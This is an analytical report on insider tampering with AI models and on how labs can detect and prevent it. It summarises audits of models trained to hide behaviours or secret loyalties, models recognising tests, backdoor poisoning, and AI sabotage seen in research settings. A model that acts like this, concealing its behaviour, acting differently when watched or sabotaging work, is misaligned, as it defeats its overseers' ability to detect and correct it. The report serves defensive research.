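*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it has learned not to admit, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. For the type of model hardest to audit, the average success rate across all the tools was about 22%.

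The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One set of models withheld information from users who might harm animals, and ordinary chat exposed this in 60 of 64 attempts. Another set gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, but one of the tools did in 29 of 32 attempts on two of these models.

Even 58% is too high an estimate for real audits. The investigator knew there was something to find and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Someone auditing a company's new model doesn't know whether anything is wrong, and people would soon lose patience with an auditor who made ten accusations per model.

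Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what its training taught it. On the same 56 models, an investigator with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, barely above the best figure Sheshadri and colleagues report. The add-on also often makes models report behaviours they don't have. When the researchers applied it to the rebuilt version of the 2025 target, the model reported 16 of its 52 habits but never the objective behind them.

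### Behaviour that never comes up in a test

A saboteur may want a model to misbehave only under rare conditions. The formula for finding bad documents in a sample also gives the chance of seeing this misbehaviour in a set of tests. The table assumes 2,100 test conversations that resemble ordinary use, followed by 10 million conversations after release.

| Share of conversations that trigger the behaviour | Chance of seeing it at least once in testing | Expected occurrences after release |
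|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.2% | 10 |

Testers can improve these odds by writing scenarios in which a saboteur is likely to act. But if none of the scenarios includes the condition that triggers the sabotage, repeating them won't reveal it.

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 by running a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences on 16 sets of tests. In ten of the sets, more than 5% of the conversations contained internal signs that the model had recognised a test. In seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned being tested.

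However, testers with enough access can examine the model's weights and training for signs of harmful behaviour that hasn't appeared yet. A model that would misbehave under some condition must carry that tendency in its weights, and something in its training must have put it there.

The translation tool helped engineers at Anthropic trace an honest mistake. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's output suggested that the model was reacting to slight cues that English wasn't the user's first language. This led the engineers to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not. Auditing agents with the same kind of tool also found the 2025 target's objective without seeing any of its training data.

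The evidence on internal tools is mixed. The translation tool often makes false claims about the text a model has just read, so its makers trust recurring themes more than details. In the tests by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, tools that read or altered a model's internals did worse than the best questioning tools. They slightly reduced the investigator's success on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

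In one experiment, checking the training data worked better than testing the finished model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Auditors who could only query the models couldn't distinguish them from ordinary ones unless they knew which politician to ask about, and even then they usually failed. The researchers also had an AI model rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations from each dataset. In the dataset where only one conversation in 32 was bad, three of the 100 received the worst rating, and one of those three was bad.

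But one in 32 is a large share, and a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss the tiny fraction that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker could craft data that looks harmless to such a check, as research on subliminal learning suggests.

A company's own testers have an advantage because they can access records and weights. Dillingham and colleagues point out that most outside auditors can only query a model, the same limit faced by the team that failed in 2025. An outsider's clean report is therefore weaker evidence than the company's own, even though the outsider is more independent.

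### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that someone has sabotaged its new model. A clean result from an audit that finds 58% of sabotaged models lowers that chance to about one in 2,400. If the audit finds only 22%, a clean result lowers it to about one in 1,300. A clean result is therefore mild reassurance at best. A conversation in which the model clearly sabotages its task is much stronger evidence than a clean result, and the auditor can show it to colleagues.

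Testing is most useful as a second chance to catch sabotage that reviewers missed, because an auditor testing the finished model has different evidence from the reviewers. If review and testing each missed 60% of sabotage, and their misses were independent, 36% would get past both.

But testing can't replace review. Review can stop a bad change before it takes effect, while a test of the finished model comes after the company has paid for the training. A bad test result doesn't identify the change responsible, and finding it may take weeks, as it did with Anthropic's accidental faults. Tests of the model would also miss sabotage that doesn't affect how it behaves, such as a change that sends the weights to an outsider or switches off the program that monitors the model.

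The tests are programs with their own data and settings, and an insider could tamper with any of these too, so somebody still has to review changes to the tests.

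## What can an AI laboratory do about insiders?

An AI laboratory can make it hard for one insider to change a model without anyone else seeing, though it can't count on reviewers or tests to catch every harmful change. Most of the defences are ordinary software engineering practices. They work well for code, prompts and settings, but less well for training runs, which engineers usually can't repeat exactly. All the defences are weaker when the insider is a senior executive or runs the review system.

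Official rules and published security advice deal mostly with the theft of models and have much less on tampering.

### Making sure nobody acts alone

The simplest defence is to require a second person's approval. The review tool blocks a change from being merged until someone other than the author has approved it. This rule would have stopped the xAI employee who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 without asking anyone, or at least made them discuss it with a colleague first. Review takes up a colleague's time and makes the author wait, and the rule doesn't help if the reviewer misses the harm or is working with the author.

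The approval should also apply to the exact text that goes into use. Google's reviewers habitually approve a change before the author makes the final corrections, which lets the author merge lines that nobody else has read. For sensitive files, the review tool could cancel the approval whenever the author edits them afterwards.

A laboratory can deny everyone the power to merge changes alone, a power Jia Tan had at xz. It can apply the same rule to every route by which a change reaches a model, including prompt editors and the scripts that start training runs. The rule gives little protection against administrators if they can switch it off.

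The main objection to requiring a colleague's approval is that an emergency at 3 a.m. may need fixing before the colleague wakes up. Companies can keep an emergency route that lets an engineer act at once, alerts several people and requires a review the next day. An insider could still do damage overnight, and people will soon ignore the alerts if engineers use the route every week.

Approval rules for shared code don't cover changes made directly on a training machine, which is where ByteDance's engineers reportedly found an altered library. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) recommends frequently comparing systems with a "gold image", an approved copy of a machine's setup. RAND proposed this to prevent theft, but it would also expose an altered library. Researchers often have good reasons to modify a library, so they would have to record each change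 or lose it when the machine restarts.

### What another reviewer adds

Suppose a laboratory assigns two reviewers to each change, and each catches 30% of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the pair catches 51%. If they miss exactly the same changes, the second reviewer doubles the work but the pair still catches only 30%.

Most pairs of reviewers are probably somewhere in between. If half of all harmful changes resemble familiar bugs, which each reviewer catches 60% of the time, and the other half exploit something neither reviewer knows about, each reviewer still catches 30% overall. Together they catch 84% of the familiar-looking changes and none of the others, or 42% overall.

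Reviewers may also read less carefully when they know someone else is reading. If this lowers each reviewer's catch rate to 20%, two independent reviewers together catch 36%. If it lowers the rate to about 16%, the pair catches no more than one careful reviewer would alone.

A second reviewer is more useful to a laboratory if they are likely to miss different things from the first. For example, a security specialist could work alongside an engineer who knows the training code, though the specialist will need longer to understand the change. Two copies of the same AI model are a poor pair for the same reasons that a model is a poor reviewer of its own code.

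An author who can choose the reviewer may choose an accomplice. If the review tool instead picks at random from 50 qualified colleagues, one of whom is an accomplice, it will pick the accomplice 2% of the time. A random colleague will usually know less about the code, though, so the author could pick one reviewer and the tool could pick a second.

### Changes too large or too opaque to read

A review tool can reject any change above a set size, say 400 lines, unless someone grants an exception. Authors then have to spend time splitting their work, and the limit can't stop a flaw as small as Åkesson's or harm that appears only when two changes combine, as in xz. Its main benefit may be to separate out changes that nobody should review by eye, since these make up most of what remains above the limit once people have split up the code they wrote themselves.

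Generated files are the easiest part of that material to handle. The author submits only the change to the source, and the build system generates the file. If the author also supplies a copy, the system rejects it unless it matches the generated file. Engineers have to make the generator produce identical output every time, which can be fiddly. They also have to review the generator, because a harmful change there would affect every file it produces.

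People can't read binary files, such as compressed archives and images, as text. A laboratory can require a script that recreates each file, or a record of its origin, and can keep the files away from the programs that build the product, as *Build Code is Still Code* proposes. Older files may have neither a script nor a record, so the laboratory has to replace them or accept the risk.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), recommends auditing the code of outside libraries and locking the version in use. A new release then can't enter the pipeline without a visible change, but security fixes also arrive later.

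Some other files also need a named owner, because a single line in them can undo defences elsewhere. These include the filters on training data, the tests that decide whether a model is ready for release, the settings that switch monitoring on, and the list of who may approve what. The review tool can automatically send the owner every change to these files, even one line in a diff of 4,000. Owners can become a bottleneck, and they need deputies to cover their holidays.

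### Matching what runs to what reviewers approved

To make a build reproducible, engineers use a fixed version of every tool and remove anything that varies between builds, such as the timestamps some programs write into their output. Two separately managed machines then build the program and compare checksums. If someone has tampered with one machine, the checksums differ.

Removing harmless differences takes considerable work, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce reproducible builds only at the fourth of their five security levels. Comparing builds also can't reveal a harmful line in the source code.

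Training runs are harder to reproduce. Tiny rounding differences, caused by processors finishing their work in a different order, can make two runs diverge. IAPS points out that the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed checksum to compare them with. It calls for research into training that auditors could replay. It also suggests saving the weights, data and settings at every step, but expects storage to be a major obstacle.

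Storage looks manageable if the laboratory saves the model's weights less often. IAPS elsewhere describes a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, one copy takes 10 terabytes, so saving a copy at each of 100,000 training steps would take a million terabytes. Saving a copy every thousand steps would take 1,000 terabytes, which a large laboratory could afford.

Auditors could then replay randomly chosen stretches of the run on clean machines. Replaying 5% of the run would add roughly 5% to the computing bill. If only one stretch had been altered, the replay would have just a 5% chance of including it, but it would expose a change that affected the whole run, such as a doctored library. This works only if replays are exact enough to tell tampering from ordinary drift.

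Signed provenance guards against someone swapping files, as long as the deployment system refuses any file without a valid provenance record. An industry standard called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades how far others can trust these records. Build level 1 requires only that a record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the people whose code it builds. RAND asks for SLSA build level 3 for all software at its own fourth security level.

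The drawback for engineers is that they must send everything through the official service, including quick repairs they could have built on their own machines. A valid record shows only how someone built a file, not that anyone reviewed the source.

IAPS wants similar records for models. Each saved version would carry a signed list of its training data, settings and test results. Before release, several people would have to approve the model, and someone independent would confirm that the version going into service is the one they approved.

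Signed records are less useful for data. A signature can prove who supplied a dataset and that nobody has altered it since, but the data may have been harmful from the start. IAPS says more research is needed before outside suppliers can credibly vouch for their data. It also suspects that companies vet the smaller datasets used late in training less strictly than text from the web. That would be a serious gap, because insiders can access those datasets and outsiders mostly can't.

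### Records that an insider can't erase

A tamper-resistant log records who changed what, in a form that even an administrator can't edit unnoticed. One method is to use storage that accepts new entries but never overwrites old ones. Another is to include in each entry a checksum of the previous one, so that the checksums no longer match if someone deletes or alters an entry. RAND's fourth level includes hardware protection for monitoring logs. IAPS recommends keeping extra copies of training data in separate places and regularly checking that they still match.

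Logs help most after something has gone wrong. At ByteDance, according to the colleagues, login records narrowed the suspects to the machine's owner and one other person. But a log doesn't stop anything by itself, and it identifies only an account, which someone else may have been using. Logs also take staff time to read and contain a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong.

Staged release limits the damage from a change that has got past every other safeguard. But the company has to run two versions for a while, and most users wait longer for the improvement. Harm that appears only under rare conditions may not show up among the first users.

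Going back to an earlier version is harder for models than for settings. If a laboratory learns that someone tampered with a dataset six months ago, it has to find every model trained on that data, and every model trained on those models' output. It can find them only if it kept records of what each model was trained on, and it can go back only if it also kept a clean older version.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend making people take holidays and rotate their duties. Problems may surface while the usual person is away. This is suited to catching sabotage that needs upkeep, as the xz backdoor did.

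### Theft gets more attention than tampering

RAND's five levels are now a common way to measure security at AI companies. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, though RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve it. RAND first addresses insiders at level 3, where it recommends an insider-threat programme and approval by several people for sensitive actions involving the model's weights.

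However, RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft or copying of weights. It describes model integrity as important but out of scope. The 2026 report extends the same levels to secret training methods, so it is also about preventing leaks. A company could meet level 3 and still let an engineer change a system prompt on their own.

Many of the measures help against both theft and sabotage, but some conflict. To prevent theft, a company cuts the number of people who can read the weights, and some of RAND's experts wanted that number in the low tens. A saboteur can alter the code or data that shapes the weights without being able to read them, and many more people need to change that code or data for their work.

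Compartmentalisation, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat as the central principle for protecting secrets, can make tampering easier to hide. It limits how many people understand each part of the pipeline well enough to review it. IAPS recommends dividing knowledge of the data filters among teams, but admits that this concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole. A laboratory could ease the conflict between secrecy and review by letting reviewers read restricted code on a controlled system that prevents copying.

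Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that follow it to say which attackers their security is meant to stop, and to include insiders among them. They must also run background checks on anyone who might be able to read or alter unreleased weights, teach staff to recognise and report insider threats, and periodically test employees' integrity. The chapter counts sabotage by AI models as an insider threat too.

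Its only specific measure against sabotage of training is to check the training data for signs of tampering. Its security appendix requires a security review of software that can access the weights, but does not require a second person to approve changes to training code, prompts or settings.

| Defence | IAPS | RAND, 2024 | EU code's security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-person approval | For releasing models and for changing datasets or data filters | For sensitive dealings with weights, from level 3 | Not listed |
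| Signed records of origin | For each saved version of a model | For all software, at level 4 | Not listed |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Yes | At level 4 | Not listed |
| Checks for tampered training data | Yes | Out of scope | Yes |
| Staff vetting or an insider programme | Stronger insider programmes | From level 3 | Background checks, training and integrity tests |

The EU code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption shows how much the commitment focuses on theft, since a thief would gain little from such a model. But a weaker model may still have millions of users, and sabotage would harm them just as much.

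In their safety frameworks, laboratories set out what they promise to do as their models become more capable. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has written an example for companies to adapt, the *Safety Security Framework*. It takes RAND's level 3 as the minimum and adds limits on unmonitored access to weights. A framework built this way will focus on theft, as RAND does, unless the company adds measures of its own.

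Outsiders can't easily tell what laboratories do. Under the EU code, companies must describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office, but they may do so privately. The public evidence comes mostly from incidents and from companies' accounts of their own practice. xAI did not promise to require review of prompt changes until someone had made one without review. At Anthropic, Claude now reviews and merges much of the lower-risk code, so the reviewer is often another copy of the model that wrote the code.

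Outside auditors may soon learn more. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These steps carry out the accord the companies signed with the White House in September. The dates come from *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that reviews by company boards are due in January.

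Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord isn't binding. Auditors usually check a company against the standard it has adopted. If the January standards require a second approval for every change to training code, data and prompts, an auditor can count the exceptions. If they require only "appropriate controls", a company could pass with the gaps it has now.

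### Do defenders have the advantage?

IAPS argues that companies and governments pay too little attention to integrity. Customers complain when a model is unavailable, so companies have a commercial reason to keep models reliable, and RAND has given them a plan for protecting secrets. Nobody has produced an equivalent plan for preventing tampering. The scope of RAND's two reports and the thin provisions in the EU code support this view, although IAPS is not neutral about the importance of its own subject.

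It recommends that the US government write voluntary standards, share intelligence about threats with AI companies, fund research and organise exercises in which experts try to break in or poison a model. The exercises seem the most useful of these because they could measure how often a laboratory catches a deliberately harmful change. No published figure gives that rate for a real laboratory.

Dave Banerjee, one of the IAPS report's two authors, is more hopeful about one kind of tampering. In a secret loyalty, someone trains a model to serve a particular person or group while hiding this from everyone else. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, argues that defenders have five advantages here that they lack against a model that develops bad goals by accident:

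- Defenders can try the attacker's method themselves and learn what traces it leaves.
- An attacker will probably need an AI system's help with the technical work, and has to ask for it in words that a monitor can read.
- One attacker is unlikely to get into every laboratory, so models from different companies can check one another.
- Once defenders trace a loyalty to its author, they can lock that person out.
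- Few people are likely beneficiaries, so testers can check for loyalty to each by name. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, or 500 to 2,000 more if testers include all the technical insiders.

Banerjee calls the point about traces a weak claim, and some of the other points depend on conditions that may not hold. An insider who edits the code by hand, as the intern at ByteDance is said to have done, leaves no incriminating request to an AI system. A laboratory can't lock out the author until it knows who that is, which took ByteDance weeks or longer. Comparing models from different companies works only while several models are about equally capable, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead.

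A laboratory could test a model for loyalty to named beneficiaries, but Lamerton and Roger's auditors usually failed to find the loyalty even when they knew which politician to ask about. A laboratory's own staff might do better. But these tests can't catch sabotage that creates no loyalty, such as making a model slightly worse at programming.

The two positions are compatible. Banerjee claims only that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental bad goals, and only if laboratories put the monitoring, logging and security in place. He isn't confident that they have, so his argument is mainly a reason to think that the neglected work would help.

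### The cost in speed and trust

IAPS accepts that many of its measures would slow people down, and says this keeps companies from adopting them. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the high-level measures that would do the most harm to productivity and culture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the constraints at level 3, and expect levels 4 and 5 to change how a company works.

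The time needed for extra review depends heavily on how many changes a rule covers. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 changes a week and an extra reviewer spends 15 minutes on each. That would take 2,500 hours a week, the full-time work of more than 60 people. Limiting the rule to the most sensitive 5% of changes would cut it to 125 hours, or about three people. The laboratory would then depend on sorting changes correctly, so the sorting rules should be among the files with named owners.

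Automatic checks take much less time and effort once engineers have built them. Comparing a live prompt with the approved text takes a fraction of a second and requires no work from honest employees. A laboratory that wants to avoid delays could start with these checks.

Measures aimed at people can do more harm to morale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include, at level 4, strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of personal relationships, controls on social media, and searches when staff leave secure areas. Researchers who can easily find another job might leave, and their replacements would know less about the code they had to review.

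Monitoring employees can also cast suspicion on innocent people. If a program that watches for unusual behaviour flagged 1% of a laboratory's 2,000 employees each year, 20 people would come under suspicion, quite possibly in a year with no saboteur. These false alarms can do more harm than false alarms about code because they can ruin careers. A fairer response to an alert would be to reread the person's recent changes, which may settle the matter without an accusation.

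Rules that apply to everyone should damage trust less than rules that single people out. An engineer has no reason to feel insulted by needing a second approval if the chief scientist needs one too. A reliable log can also clear an innocent person as well as expose a guilty one.

AI agents don't raise the same concerns about morale, but they don't fit existing procedures. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* lists sabotage among the behaviours that models have shown in research settings. Specialists in staff vetting have decades of experience with untrustworthy insiders, but *I’m Sorry Dave* (2025) finds no meaningful exchange between that field and AI. Some vetting methods would need replacing. A background check means little for a model, for example, but a laboratory can run the same model through thousands of tempting situations, which it couldn't do with an employee.

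Limits on access carry over more directly, and a laboratory can withhold an agent's power to approve or deploy code without hurting anyone's feelings.

### When the insider is in charge

Every defence described so far relies on someone honest controlling it. IAPS warns that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review their work. It cites Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence that concentrated power without accountability can lead to fraud. If leaders want a harmful change, it may pass review with all the required approvals.

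Banerjee, too, worries most about company leaders and states. Executives may be able to bypass monitoring, and he expects them to be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that an institution's leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. A leader who wants to misuse a company today needs engineers to cooperate, and some may refuse or tell others. As AI agents do more of the work, fewer people are in a position to object.

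The engineers who run the review system have similar power at a lower level. They might be able to add themselves to the list of approvers or turn off a check for an hour. Changes to the review system's code and settings therefore need approval from outside that team, and its logs should go to a machine that the team doesn't manage.

Splitting a key is a stronger version of the same idea. With threshold cryptography, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend from level 3, a company can divide a signing key among, say, five people so that any three must cooperate to use it. No administrator can then release a model alone. But the calculation for the two reviewers applies here too. If all five report to the same executive, who can dismiss them, they may act as one person. Giving some shares of the key to people whose jobs don't depend on that executive, such as staff at an outside auditor,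 would be safer, though it would slow urgent releases.

The EU code suggests that a committee of the board oversee the company's management of serious risks, and that the executive who monitors that work not also run research or product development. This helps only if the committee gets information that the chief executive hasn't filtered. Direct access to the logs and an auditor who reports to the board would make that more likely.

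Employees are another source of information, since most orders need someone to carry them out. An engineer told to skip a review may have nobody inside the company to report it to. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for such reports, with an option to remain anonymous, because they considered existing legal protection for whistleblowers too limited.
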